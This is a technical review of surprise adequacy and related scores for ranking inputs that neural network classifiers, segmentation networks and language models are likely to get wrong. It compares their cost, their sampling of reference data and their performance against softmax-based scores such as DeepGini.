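Multimodal MDSA (MMDSA) first divides the references into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each trace to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its traces. The tester then finds the cluster closest to the new trace and computes MDSA with only that cluster's mean and covariance. In the example, an input at 5 gets a score of 0, and an input at 0 gets a score of 5 whichever cluster is used.

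Someone has to choose K. Kim and Yoo use the silhouette score for MMDSA, which compares a trace's average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

S = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the reference at 6, a is 2 and b is 11, so S is 0.82. The average over all four references is 0.80. Splitting one pair to make three clusters lowers the average to 0.39, if a trace alone in its cluster scores 0, so the tester keeps two clusters. The silhouette score can't be used to evaluate a single cluster, because b is defined only when there are at least two. There are other ways to choose the number of components in a GMM, and *Clotho* adjusts that number as its reference set grows.

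K-means and the usual method of fitting a GMM both start from random positions and can produce different clusters on different runs, so Kim and Yoo averaged each score over five runs. A GMM component can also shrink onto a single reference, where its density rises without limit and makes that spot look extremely familiar.

Every component also needs its own covariance matrix. For a Llama hidden state, a full matrix would have about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred labelled inputs, so Yoon and colleagues apply PCA first. With 10 dimensions and five components, the starting point for *Clotho*, the whole mixture has 329 adjustable numbers. That is still a lot for a few hundred inputs, particularly since only the passing ones are used.

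Yoon and colleagues found a case in which using one centre fails. When they asked Llama to repair invalid JSON, a text format for structured data, the inputs formed several clusters in its hidden states. Llama handled most inputs in one outlying cluster correctly. MDSA predicted that most of them would fail because they were far from the main centre, but *Clotho* predicted that they would pass. Over the whole task, the Spearman correlation with the share of correct answers was 0.16 for MDSA and 0.38 for *Clotho*. *Clotho* also uses more carefully selected references, but a five-component mixture with randomly chosen references reached 0.32, so most of the gain probably came from the mixture.

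More centres do not always help. In the task of correcting misspelt words, the hidden states formed one large cluster, with passing inputs towards one side and failing inputs towards the other. MDSA did slightly better than *Clotho* on this task, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.38.

### Comparing an input only with its predicted class

A classifier already sorts inputs into classes, so the tester can simply divide the references by class. Kim and colleagues recommended this for LSA from the start. If the network assigns the new input to class c, the tester uses only the references that the network also assigned to c. An input can be unusual for its class even when it resembles the training data as a whole.

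Suppose the network assigns input r to class A, but its trace, (0, 5.5), is right next to the B trace at (0, 6). This is probably a mistake, the kind a tester wants to find. When LSA is computed from all five reference traces with the width-1 kernel, it is 3.57 for r and 3.93 for p, so r seems more ordinary than p. When only the A traces are used, LSA is 13.35 for r and 3.70 for p, so r seems much more unusual.

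Weiss and Tonella treat the predicted class as another kind of cluster and make per-class versions of every score except DSA, which already uses classes. These are PC-LSA, PC-MDSA, PC-MLSA and PC-MMDSA. The last two allow several groups within each class, which suits the word-labelling networks that Kim and Yoo studied. But each division leaves fewer references to estimate from. A training set of 50,000 images in 100 classes has 500 per class, and splitting each class into five equal clusters leaves 100 in each.

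Per-class LSA has another weakness when testers combine all classes in one ranking. The term ½ log |C| in the formula that links LSA to MDSA is constant within a class but differs between classes. For example, one neuron's activations might have a standard deviation of 0.1 in a tight class and 10 in a loose one. An input at the centre of the loose class then has an LSA of 3.22. An input three standard deviations from the centre of the tight class has an LSA of 3.12, so it ranks lower although it is far more unusual for its class. With many neurons, the term can differ much more between classes. MDSA avoids the problem by measuring each input in units of its own class's spread, and DSA avoids it by dividing one distance by another.

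### Cost as references and neurons increase

The scores differ most in how the computation they need grows with the size of the reference set. The table shows the main terms, leaving out constant factors and the computation needed to run the network. K is the number of components or clusters.

| Score | Preparation, done once | Each new input | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | N·d² + d³ | N·d | N·d + d² |
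| DSA | none | N·d | N·d |
| MDSA | N·d² + d³ | d² | d² |
| MLSA | K·(N·d² + d³) per round of fitting | K·d² | K·d² |
| MMDSA | clustering, then N·d² + K·d³ | K·d + d² | K·d² |

LSA and DSA compare each new trace with every relevant reference, so doubling the reference set doubles the work. Scoring a test set that grows along with the training set therefore takes quadratic time. The per-class version of LSA does less work because it skips the other classes, and testers can speed up both LSA and DSA by using only a sample of the training data. With MDSA, scoring time doesn't depend on the number of references once the mean and the inverse covariance have been computed. The driving project could store both and reuse them for every new pixel.

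With 6,000 references and 128 neurons, LSA needs roughly 6,000 × 128 = 768,000 multiplications for each input, while MDSA needs about 128² = 16,384. Longer traces reduce MDSA's advantage, because doubling d doubles the work for LSA and DSA but quadruples it for MDSA. For a single input, MDSA needs fewer multiplications only when there are more references than neurons. With 500 references and the 4,096 numbers of a Llama hidden state, comparing the input with every reference takes about 2 million multiplications, while MDSA takes about 17 million. Reducing the hidden state to 10 dimensions makes both amounts negligible.

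Training KDE with Scott's rule takes time proportional to N, the number of references, because the rule needs only the covariance matrix. Weiss and Tonella describe KDE training as taking quadratic or even cubic time in N, which can be true when it includes a search for the best bandwidth.

Kim and colleagues give MDSA's preparation time as N·d² + d^2.373 for N references and d neurons, where the second term is the time to invert the covariance matrix with the fastest algorithm they cite. They expect the inversion to take most of this time for typical networks, but that would require d^0.373 to be greater than N. Even for all 76,267 neurons of their ImageNet network, d^0.373 is only about 66, so the inversion would take longer only with fewer than 66 references. In practice, computing the covariance matrix takes most of the preparation time beyond running the network.

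Memory can be a tighter limit than time, especially for DSA. Weiss and Tonella give the example of 60,000 reference traces with 1,600 neurons each, which take up 384 megabytes. Comparing many inputs with all the references at once saves time, but with eight parallel threads handling 32 inputs each, the intermediate results can reach 98.3 gigabytes. Smaller batches use less memory but take longer. The covariance matrix that MDSA needs for the same layer takes up about 10 megabytes.

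## Training data as the reference set

The time and memory needed to compute surprise scores depend heavily on the size of the reference set, which is the whole training set in Kim and colleagues' original design. The reference traces are specific to one set of weights, so the tester has to record them again whenever the developers retrain the network.

### Grouping by predicted class

Per-class scores use only the references that the network assigned to the new input's class. These groups do not depend on the dataset's labels, so a training picture labelled "cat" that the network classifies as a dog goes into the dog group. DSA also groups references by predicted class. The testingautomated-usi code examples for the dnn-tip library give DSA the network's predictions for the training inputs, without their true labels.

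The new input has no label, so the tester knows only its predicted class. Sorting the references by predicted class too makes the comparison consistent. It also means the score never uses the training labels directly, although the network learned from them.

Grouping by predicted label has a drawback when the network is wrong about some of its training data. In the two-neuron example, input r, a probable mistake with trace (0, 5.5), had an LSA of 13.35 among the A traces, against 3.70 for the ordinary input p. Suppose the training set also contains a picture of a B that the network mistakes for an A, with trace (0, 5). That trace joins the A group, half a unit from r. The LSA of r falls to 3.57 because the group now contains a similar mistake, and that of p rises to 3.93, so the probable mistake ranks below the ordinary input. Grouping by true label would have put the picture in the B group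 and left the LSA of r at 13.35.

Wrong labels have the opposite effect. Suppose someone labelled a picture of an A as a B, but the network still assigns it to A, and its trace is (3.5, 0). If the tester groups traces by predicted class, this becomes one more A trace, and the DSA of p falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Grouping by label would make it a B trace among the A traces, half a unit from p's nearest A reference at (4, 0). The DSA of p would then rise to 2.0, so one labelling error would move an ordinary input towards the top of the ranking.

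Grouping by prediction therefore tolerates labelling errors that the network has not learned, but hides mistakes that the network repeats. How much this matters depends on the network's accuracy on the training data. If its predictions match 99.9% of the labels on 50,000 training pictures, 50 pictures fall in a different group from their label. If they match 90%, 5,000 do. Since training inputs have labels, a tester could remove the ones the network gets wrong. The original method keeps them, whereas Yoon and colleagues use only correctly handled inputs as references for language models.

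Noisy training items can distort the score even when the network classifies them correctly, as the stray trace did in the DSA example. This weakness inspired one of the methods for choosing a smaller reference set.

### How much training data the scores need

Weiss and colleagues expected each additional training input to improve the scores less than the one before, so that a large enough sample could replace the full set. They tried three ways of drawing the sample, including uniform sampling, which picks training inputs at random and on average preserves the distribution of traces.

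Unsurprising-first sampling is meant to leave out noise by computing LSA for the training inputs and keeping only the lowest-scoring share of each predicted class. If the target is one third and a class has 6,000 inputs, it keeps the 2,000 least surprising. It may also discard rare but valid examples, such as a 7 with a crossbar, which could make new inputs of the same kind score as more surprising than they should.

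Neighbour-free sampling removes near-duplicates from each class until no two remaining traces are closer than a chosen distance ε. If every discarded trace is within 0.1 of one that stays, the distance from any new input to its nearest reference can grow by at most 0.1, so DSA should hardly change. But the tester has to find an ε that gives the desired sample size, and in the worst case the sampling takes time proportional to the square of the number of training inputs. It only has to run once per trained network, and it can process the classes in parallel.

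Weiss and colleagues used only uniform sampling for LSA. Outliers hardly affect LSA, so removing them helps little, and removing near-duplicates would thin out the dense regions that LSA is supposed to measure.

They tested the samples on the 100 MNIST networks described earlier. The task was to tell original digits from digits altered by the FGSM attack, and from digits with more realistic corruptions such as changed contrast. With a third of the training data, DSA lost less than 1% of its ROC-AUC on the attacked images under uniform or neighbour-free sampling, and less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. On the corrupted images, all three sampling methods did well, with uniform sampling slightly ahead. Sampling reduced LSA's performance somewhat more, particularly on the attacked images, but LSA still worked well with half the data.

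The simplest method did best, but the test used MNIST, a clean dataset with little noise for unsurprising-first sampling to remove. Weiss and colleagues call for tests on noisy and unbalanced data. On unbalanced data, a uniform sample may also leave very few references for a rare class.

In the study, rewriting the DSA code to process inputs in batches on several processor cores reduced running time more than sampling did. It cut the time for 10,000 test images on a desktop computer from 132 seconds to 4, without discarding any training data. For LSA, using a tenth of the training data cut the time on a laptop from 4.24 seconds to 0.84.

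In 2023, Kim and colleagues checked whether sampling changes the ranking. They drew uniform samples of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the training data, repeated this 20 times, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings based on each sample and on the full set. The table shows the results for 10%. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and Chauffeur, like Dave-2, steers a car.

| Dataset or network | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
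|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | failed | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Dave-2 | 0.92 | – | 0.99 |
| Chauffeur | 0.97 | – | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | failed | – | 0.75 |

Excluding ImageNet, the correlations that could be computed average 0.92, and scoring was 5.3 times faster on average. DSA sped up the most, running about eleven times faster, while MDSA ran only 1.6 times faster because it was already fast. For all four of these classifiers, MDSA on the full training set took less time than DSA on a tenth of it, so a tester whose only problem is speed may do better to switch to a faster score than to shrink the reference set.

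DSA has the lowest correlation on three of the four classifiers, yet it loses very little in the MNIST sampling test. Both results can hold because Spearman correlation also falls when original images swap ranks with each other, which does not affect ROC-AUC. Neither measure directly shows how many of the same inputs stay in the first three hundred, the number that matters to a tester who can label only three hundred.

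On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, MDSA took 4 hours and 15 minutes with the full training set. With 10% of the images, it took 27 minutes, but the ranking had a correlation of only 0.75 with the full-set ranking. With 30%, it took 78 minutes and the correlation rose to 0.96. LSA's correlation at 30% was 0.92. Running the training images through the network took about 70% of the total time, which is why sampling helped MDSA much more on ImageNet than on the small datasets.

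The weak results all involve few references per class. A tenth of CIFAR-10 leaves about 500 images per class for a layer of 128 neurons, and MDSA reaches a correlation of 0.98. A tenth of CIFAR-100 leaves about 50 per class for 64 neurons. With 150 per class, the correlation for MDSA rises to 0.96. Using ten per cent of the training data is therefore a poor rule for a dataset with many classes. It is safer to check that the references in each predicted class comfortably outnumber the neurons.

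Sampling to save memory is less necessary with MDSA. Weiss and Tonella point out that a program can update the covariance matrix as traces arrive, without storing them all.

### Retraining the network changes the scores

Training the same architecture twice on the same data produces two different networks, because the weights start from random values and many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The same image therefore gets a different trace in each network, and possibly a different place in the ranking.

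Across the 100 MNIST networks, the ROC-AUC of LSA on attacked images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, with a mean of 0.924 and a standard deviation of 0.014. DSA scored higher and varied less, with a mean of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.008. On corrupted images, LSA ranged from 0.758 to 0.795 and DSA from 0.828 to 0.842. Discarding two thirds of the references therefore lowered DSA's ROC-AUC by about as much as it ordinarily varies between training runs.

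Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and taking the mean. This is good advice for researchers, because a comparison of two scores on a single network can easily favour the worse one. It is less clearly right for a tester who has to find the failures of one deployed network. Averaging would favour inputs that are unusual for the architecture in general, and could lower the rank of those that only the deployed network gets wrong. LSA values from different networks are also on different scales, so averaging the ranks would make more sense than averaging the raw scores.

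The evidence comes from one dataset. It shows that LSA can be sensitive to training randomness, but Weiss and colleagues leave open whether LSA is generally more sensitive than DSA.

### Generated images in place of training data

A tester may not have the training data, because developers often use a network that someone else trained and the data may contain private or copyrighted material. The research group COINSE notes in *Clotho is accepted to FSE 2026* (2025) that comparing an input with the training data is infeasible in practice for large language models. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) proposes generating substitute data for image classifiers.

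DANDI uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. For each class, the tester prompts the model with "A real image of" followed by the class name, and varies the starting noise to get different pictures. The tester then shrinks the pictures to the classifier's input size, runs them through the classifier and records their traces. The rest is ordinary LSA, with the generated pictures as the reference set. Kim and Yoo recorded the layer just before the output and used PCA to shorten the traces, because KDE could not handle them at full length.

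The tester can also use the prompt to decide what counts as normal. Kim and Yoo give the example of a fruit classifier. At a shop's checkout its inputs should be good apples, but in a jam factory it may also have to recognise worm-eaten ones, and the tester can prompt for both.

Kim and Yoo tested DANDI on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on VGG16, a 16-layer ImageNet network, for which they used 15 of the 1,000 classes. As a first check, they had the networks classify the generated pictures. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.6% of them correctly, compared with 77.1% of the real test images. For the five ImageNet food classes, accuracy was 91.9% on generated pictures and 79.1% on real ones. They take this as a sign that the generated pictures are valid. It may also mean that the pictures are too typical, in which case a real pizza photographed in bad light would look more surprising when compared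 with them than with real training images.

Kim and Yoo then scored the same test images against the real and the generated references. The raw scores often covered different ranges, so a threshold set with one reference set will not work with the other. They rescaled both score distributions to the same mean and spread, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. It averaged 0.131 on CIFAR-10 and stayed between 0.065 and 0.202 on ImageNet. They call the distributions "statistically indistinguishable", which is too strong because the divergence measures the size of a difference without testing whether it is due to chance. Two score distributions can also have the same shape even if they rank the images differently.

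Rank correlation is more informative. Within each class, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.852 on ImageNet. The lowest value was 0.712, for frogs, and the highest was 0.969, for cats. The correlation for trucks was also low, at 0.783. Kim and Yoo traced this to the prompt, which asked for any truck, whereas CIFAR-10 counts only large trucks and excludes pickups. Changing the prompt to "a big truck" raised the correlation to 0.820. A tester without the training data may never learn that the class had such a rule.

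For frogs and trucks, the accuracy curves from the real and generated reference sets differed mainly at the start of the ranking, which is the part a tester would label. With both reference sets, accuracy further down the ranking rose as surprise fell.

The last experiment tested whether highly ranked images can reveal damage to a network. Kim and Yoo added random noise to some of the weights, just enough to make the damage detectable but hard to detect. They selected the most surprising of the test images that the undamaged network classified correctly. For each class, they then checked over 20 runs whether the damaged network did significantly worse on these images.

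| Images selected per class | Classes where real references exposed the damage | Classes where DANDI did |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ImageNet, 50 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ImageNet, 70 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

DANDI is never behind, but it leads by at most one class, which is too small a margin to show that generated references are better. The comparison also has no baseline of randomly chosen images, so it can't show how much either ranking helped. On ImageNet, the 20 runs came from one network with dropout left on, because training 20 separate networks would have taken too much computation. Kim and Yoo acknowledge that this may understate how much separately trained networks vary.

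DANDI needs classes that a short prompt can describe and the image generator can draw, such as pizza and pelicans. A hospital's scans or a factory's rare defects may not meet these conditions, yet owners are most likely to keep these kinds of data private. A tester who can obtain even a small part of the real training data should probably use that instead. On CIFAR-10, LSA with a tenth of the real images had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, compared with 0.881 for DANDI. The comparison is rough because DANDI's figure is an average of correlations within single classes.

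## How well surprise ranks errors in image and text classifiers

A tester who has a surprise score for every input can label the most surprising inputs first. Kim and colleagues originally wanted to judge whole test sets, and in 2018 they proposed surprise coverage, which measures how widely a set's inputs spread over the range of surprise scores.

### Covering the range or starting at the top

To calculate surprise coverage, the tester chooses a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the score and divides the range between them into n equal buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain the score of at least one input in the test set X:

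SC(X) = (number of buckets bᵢ with SA(x) in bᵢ for some x in X) / n

bᵢ = (L + (i − 1)(U − L)/n, L + i(U − L)/n]

The 2018 formula fixed L at 0. In 2023, Kim and colleagues let the tester choose it, which makes room for negative LSA values.

Suppose the scores are DSA values, L is 0, U is 2 and there are four buckets, each 0.5 wide. Inputs that score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.6 cover the first and third buckets, so coverage is 0.5. The input that scores 2.6 does not count toward coverage because its score is above U.

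The upper limit excludes inputs that are too surprising to be useful tests, but there is no rule for setting it. Kim and colleagues chose the limits by hand. For LSA on the steering network Dave-2, they used an upper limit of 150 in 2018 and 80 in 2023. Coverage figures based on different limits are not comparable.

Labelling inputs in descending order of surprise puts the most unusual ones first, however extreme they are, and the score doesn't measure whether they are unusual in a way that matters. Kim and colleagues found that some high-scoring, computer-altered road images were barely distorted but had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data. Whether such an image is a useful test depends on the light the car will drive in. Studies of ranking on standard datasets are little help in judging the risk of labelling irrelevant inputs, because they count every misclassified input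 as useful.

A tester can also rank inputs by coverage, repeatedly picking one that falls in a bucket that is still empty. This selects familiar inputs early, which delays finding errors. On the ordinary MNIST digits, Weiss and Tonella found an APFD of roughly 65% for coverage orders based on DSA and LSA. Ranking by raw score, highest first, gave 92% for DSA and 87% for LSA. They describe the coverage orders as only mildly worse, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of more than 20 points.

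### Early evidence that surprising inputs fail more often

In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell as they added more surprising images, which supports ranking images from most to least surprising when looking for errors. In 2023 they found the same pattern on house numbers, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with networks whose overall accuracy ranged from 51% to 93%.

The curves show that surprise is related to error, but a tester also needs to know whether another score would find more errors. The obvious rival is the softmax output, which a classifier computes anyway. Byun and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 with four networks trained on MNIST and tested on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. They ranked the digits by DSA and by the entropy of the softmax values p₁ to p_C, where C is the number of classes:

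entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the softmax value and high when several classes share it. The third score was the entropy of the average output over 100 runs of each digit, with dropout left on after training.

The table gives their version of APFD, in which a perfect order scores 100.

| Network | Accuracy on EMNIST | Softmax entropy | Dropout | DSA, last layer |
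|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 |
| B | 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 |
| C | 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 |
| D | 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 |

All three scores work well, and DSA is never more than 0.6 points from softmax entropy. Byun and colleagues trained each network only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Adding a second layer to the traces had a larger effect in one case, lowering DSA on network B from 90.99 to 87.06.

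Byun and colleagues also concluded that ranking works better on more accurate networks. This is hard to judge from their measure, because a random order would score about 51 on network A and 58 on network D. Converting the DSA results to ROC-AUC removes this difference and gives about 0.94 for A and 0.86 for D, which supports their conclusion.

### Leaving road scenes unlabelled

The strongest case for using surprise in practice comes from *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, a 2020 study with Hyundai. The study's network performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as road, lane or vehicle to every pixel. People label these images by colouring in each region, which takes far longer than naming a digit. At Google's prices at the time, with three workers per image, labelling one second of video would have cost roughly $300 to $600.

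The researchers measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the network's region and the labelled region share, divided by the number in either. If both regions have 100 pixels and share 80, IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. To score a class in a new image, the researchers sampled 1,000 pixels that the network had assigned to it and averaged their surprise.

More surprising images tended to have worse segmentations. The Spearman correlation between MDSA and IoU was −0.46 for lanes, −0.56 for vehicles, −0.61 for road markings and −0.72 for the road itself. It was only −0.22 for the "void" class, which covered everything outside the road and had no consistent appearance. LSA gave similar correlations but processed 249 pixels a second, compared with about 55,000 for MDSA. The most surprising images often showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong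 headlights at night, so the engineers also got an idea of what to film next.

The study's main result is that engineers could save "up to 50%" of labelling costs by leaving the least surprising half of the test images unlabelled and assuming that the network had segmented them perfectly. For vehicles, lanes and road markings, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5, the threshold for a serious error, so up to fifty serious errors per class could go unnoticed in a thousand skipped images. With a stricter threshold, more of the skipped images would count as missed errors.

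The saving came from a trade-off that suited this network and these images, and the researchers recommend a pilot study before relying on it elsewhere. The 5% means little without the error rate over all images. If the network had made serious errors on 5% of them, skipping images at random would have given the same figure. The correlations suggest that surprise does better than random skipping, but they don't show by how much. Skipping images also inflates the network's measured performance, because the engineers count every skipped image as perfect.

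### Simple softmax scores usually find errors sooner

The main challenge to surprise comes from Weiss and Tonella, who compared 39 ranking methods in a study with 32,200 trained networks. It replicated and extended the work of Feng and colleagues, who had introduced a score called DeepGini. If p_c is the softmax value for class c, then

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²

Softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a DeepGini score of about 0.49, while values of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.04. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first. DeepGini needs no reference set, no choice of layer and no access to the hidden neurons. Weiss and Tonella also tried a simpler score, one minus the highest softmax value, which is 0.33 for the first set of values.

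Feng and colleagues had found that DeepGini outperformed surprise coverage, but their comparison favoured DeepGini. They did not try ranking inputs by raw surprise, from highest to lowest, and they used adversarial images to create additional errors. Most attacks change an image only until a wrong class scores slightly higher than the correct one, so the correct class often keeps a high softmax value. DeepGini easily detects these close scores because it is computed from the same output that the attack manipulates. Weiss and Tonella also considered adversarial images unrepresentative of the inputs a network receives in use.

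They therefore added corrupted inputs, which imitate ordinary damage and don't depend on the network. For images, the changes included noise, blur and altered brightness. For the film reviews in the IMDb dataset, the changes imitated typing errors, bad autocorrection, wrong autocompletion and poorly chosen synonyms. DeepGini's APFD on MNIST was over 98% with adversarial images but 87.80% with corrupted ones.

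The table shows average APFD over repeated training runs. Each "corrupted" test set also contains the ordinary inputs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Test set | DSA | PC-LSA | PC-MDSA | DeepGini | One minus highest softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 92.48% | 87.47% | 89.86% | 98.22% | 98.22% |
| MNIST, corrupted | 69.73% | 65.13% | 68.64% | 87.80% | 88.09% |
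| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 76.71% | 60.99% | 64.34% | 86.35% | 86.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 71.48% | 64.26% | 64.29% | 72.36% | 72.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 61.17% | 49.77% | 56.13% | 70.89% | 70.81% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 57.93% | 47.28% | 52.98% | 68.90% | 68.79% |
| IMDb, ordinary | 66.20% | 55.83% | 65.78% | 73.52% | 73.52% |
| IMDb, corrupted | 65.18% | 56.14% | 64.14% | 68.93% | 68.93% |

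Both softmax scores beat every surprise score on all eight test sets. DSA comes within a point only on corrupted Fashion-MNIST. The advantage of the softmax scores is statistically significant over the repeated runs, with large effect sizes. DeepGini and the simpler softmax score do not differ significantly.

The CIFAR-10 figures look low partly because the network misclassified about 31% of the ordinary images, which limits APFD to about 85%. The equivalent ROC-AUC values are about 0.80 for DeepGini, 0.66 for DSA and 0.50 for PC-LSA, which is no better than chance. The PC-LSA result conflicts with the curves of Kim and colleagues, which show accuracy falling as LSA rises on the same dataset. Their network had a different architecture and classified 82% of the images correctly. LSA may therefore work on one network and fail on another, even on the same dataset.

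DSA was also the slowest of these scores on images. It took an average of 1,060 seconds to order an MNIST test set, while PC-LSA took 152, PC-MDSA 60 and DeepGini 1. That delay may not matter to a tester who will spend an hour labelling 300 images, but it would matter for a product that collects new inputs all day. Its weaker ranking is a more serious drawback, because it wastes labelling effort however fast the computer is.

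Softmax probably ranks errors better than the surprise scores because many errors in these datasets involve inputs that resemble two classes at once. When a digit looks like both a 4 and a 9, the softmax values show this directly. LSA and MDSA measure only how unusual the trace is for the predicted class. DSA also takes the nearest other class into account, which may explain why it was the best surprise score on all eight test sets.

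The IMDb reviews are the only text in the comparison, and the network classified each one as positive or negative. With two classes, every softmax score in the study depends only on the higher of the two values and ranks the inputs identically, so DeepGini and the simpler score have the same APFD. Dividing each class into several groups had seemed promising for text but did not help much. On the ordinary reviews, PC-MLSA reached 55.95%, almost the same as PC-LSA, and PC-MMDSA reached 60.43%, worse than PC-MDSA.

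One measure of uncertainty, which leaves dropout on and checks how often repeated predictions disagree, gave the best result on corrupted MNIST, 90.59%, but only 60.38% on the ordinary reviews, well below DSA. It also needed 200 runs per input.

These results make a softmax score the sensible default for an ordinary classifier, though Weiss and Tonella warn that adversarial inputs easily fool it. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, so softmax scores can't rank its inputs. LSA and MDSA can, which gives surprise a clearer role there.

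### Classifiers adapted to new conditions

Developers often fine-tune a trained network by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples from a new setting. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, studied 68 fine-tuned image classifiers. They started from networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned them on images with one of seven kinds of corruption. They compared their own method, MetaSel, with ten existing ones, including LSA, DSA, MDSA and DeepGini.

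They measured test relative coverage (TRC), which suits small labelling budgets. If k inputs in the pool fail and the tester labels the first b, then

TRC = failure@b / min(b, k)

For example, suppose 200 inputs in the pool fail. Finding 60 of them among the first 100 gives a TRC of 60/100, or 0.60. Finding 150 among the first 300 gives 150/200, or 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1 at any budget.

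Abbasishahkoo and colleagues identify the best existing method for 23 networks with medium corruption, at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the test set. No surprise score was best in any of these 92 cases, though DSA did better than LSA and MDSA, as Weiss and Tonella had also found. Simple softmax scores were best in only six cases, and more elaborate methods were best in the rest.

Meta-model ranked first most often, in 43 cases. It combines the classifier's uncertainty with the disagreement among several separately trained copies. DATIS came next with 27 and is closer to surprise, because it also measures distances between hidden activations. It finds the training inputs nearest to the new one, gives closer neighbours more weight, and divides the total weight of the strongest other class by that of the predicted class. If ten neighbours are equally close, and six have the predicted label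 and four share another, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

DATIS uses several neighbours and their true labels, while DSA uses two reference traces and the network's predictions. DATIS's results suggest that distances between activations contain useful information about errors, but that DSA uses it poorly.

MetaSel trains a small additional network to predict errors. It compares the classifier's outputs before and after fine-tuning, on the assumption that inputs on which the two disagree are more likely to be misclassified. On the networks with medium corruption, it closed an average of 28% to 33% of the gap between the best existing method and a perfect TRC, depending on the budget. MetaSel needs the original network and labelled examples from both the original and new settings. All the new settings were artificial corruptions of familiar datasets, so the results may not hold for natural changes.

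The running times weaken the usual objection that surprise is slow. On MNIST, MDSA ranked the test set in 1.08 seconds and DeepGini in 1.16, while LSA took 5.40 and DSA 165. With a much deeper network for CIFAR-100, MDSA took 48 seconds and DeepGini 27. A better reason to reject MDSA is that it finds fewer errors.

### Choosing inputs for retraining

Developers can also add the inputs they have labelled to the training data and retrain the network. An input that reveals an error is not always the most useful one to learn from, so surprise could help with retraining even if it ranks errors poorly.

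Kim and colleagues tested this in 2018 with adversarial images. They defined four nested ranges of surprise, from the lowest quarter to the full range, and drew 100 images at random from each. They trained the network for five more passes over the chosen images, then measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images. They did this 20 times. The table gives the average results for MNIST with the FGSM attack and DSA, along with those from their 2023 repeat of the experiment.

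| Images used for retraining | Accuracy, 2018 | Accuracy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.65% | 12.29% |
| Lowest quarter of the range | 15.60% | 24.57% |
| Lowest half | 19.67% | 28.03% |
| Lowest three quarters | 26.37% | 27.67% |
| Full range | 27.69% | 28.86% |

The 2018 abstract reports an improvement of up to 77.5%. This is the relative increase in accuracy on adversarial images, from 15.60% after retraining on the least surprising images to 27.69% after retraining on the full range. The paper's text gives the higher figure as 28.69%, but that would be an increase of 84%, so it must be a misprint. The gain is about 12 percentage points, and the network retrained on the full range still misclassified more than 70% of the adversarial images.

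In the 2023 repetition, the improvement in the same comparison was only 17.5%. Kim and colleagues counted 66 combinations of network, attack and score. The full range was best in 39 of them, but the differences were usually small and followed no consistent pattern. On CIFAR-100, retraining on any of the selections reduced accuracy against one attack from 44% to about 40%. Kim and colleagues now advise against using surprise alone to guide retraining.

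Drawing images at random from the full range is almost the same as ignoring surprise, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing images by surprise beats choosing them at random. The results do suggest that developers should not restrict themselves to familiar images.

Byun and colleagues compared the two by retraining their four digit-classification networks with 600 additional images. Choosing the images by last-layer DSA matched or beat random choice every time. Accuracy was 98.18% against 97.48% on network A, and 91.87% against 90.57% on network D. Softmax entropy did worse than random choice on C and D. These results favour surprise, but each comes from a single training run.

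The Hyundai researchers also did only one run per selection. They added high-surprise, low-surprise or random images to a base set of 16,750. With the base set alone, the IoU for vehicle bodies was 0.383.

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Choosing high-surprise images gave the best result only for the smallest addition, and by just 0.002. Every selection improved IoU by at least 0.04, but the choice of images never changed it by more than 0.015. The researchers suggest that surprise matters most when a team can add only a few images. The table offers little support for that, since doubling the number of high-surprise images made the result worse, probably because of noise.

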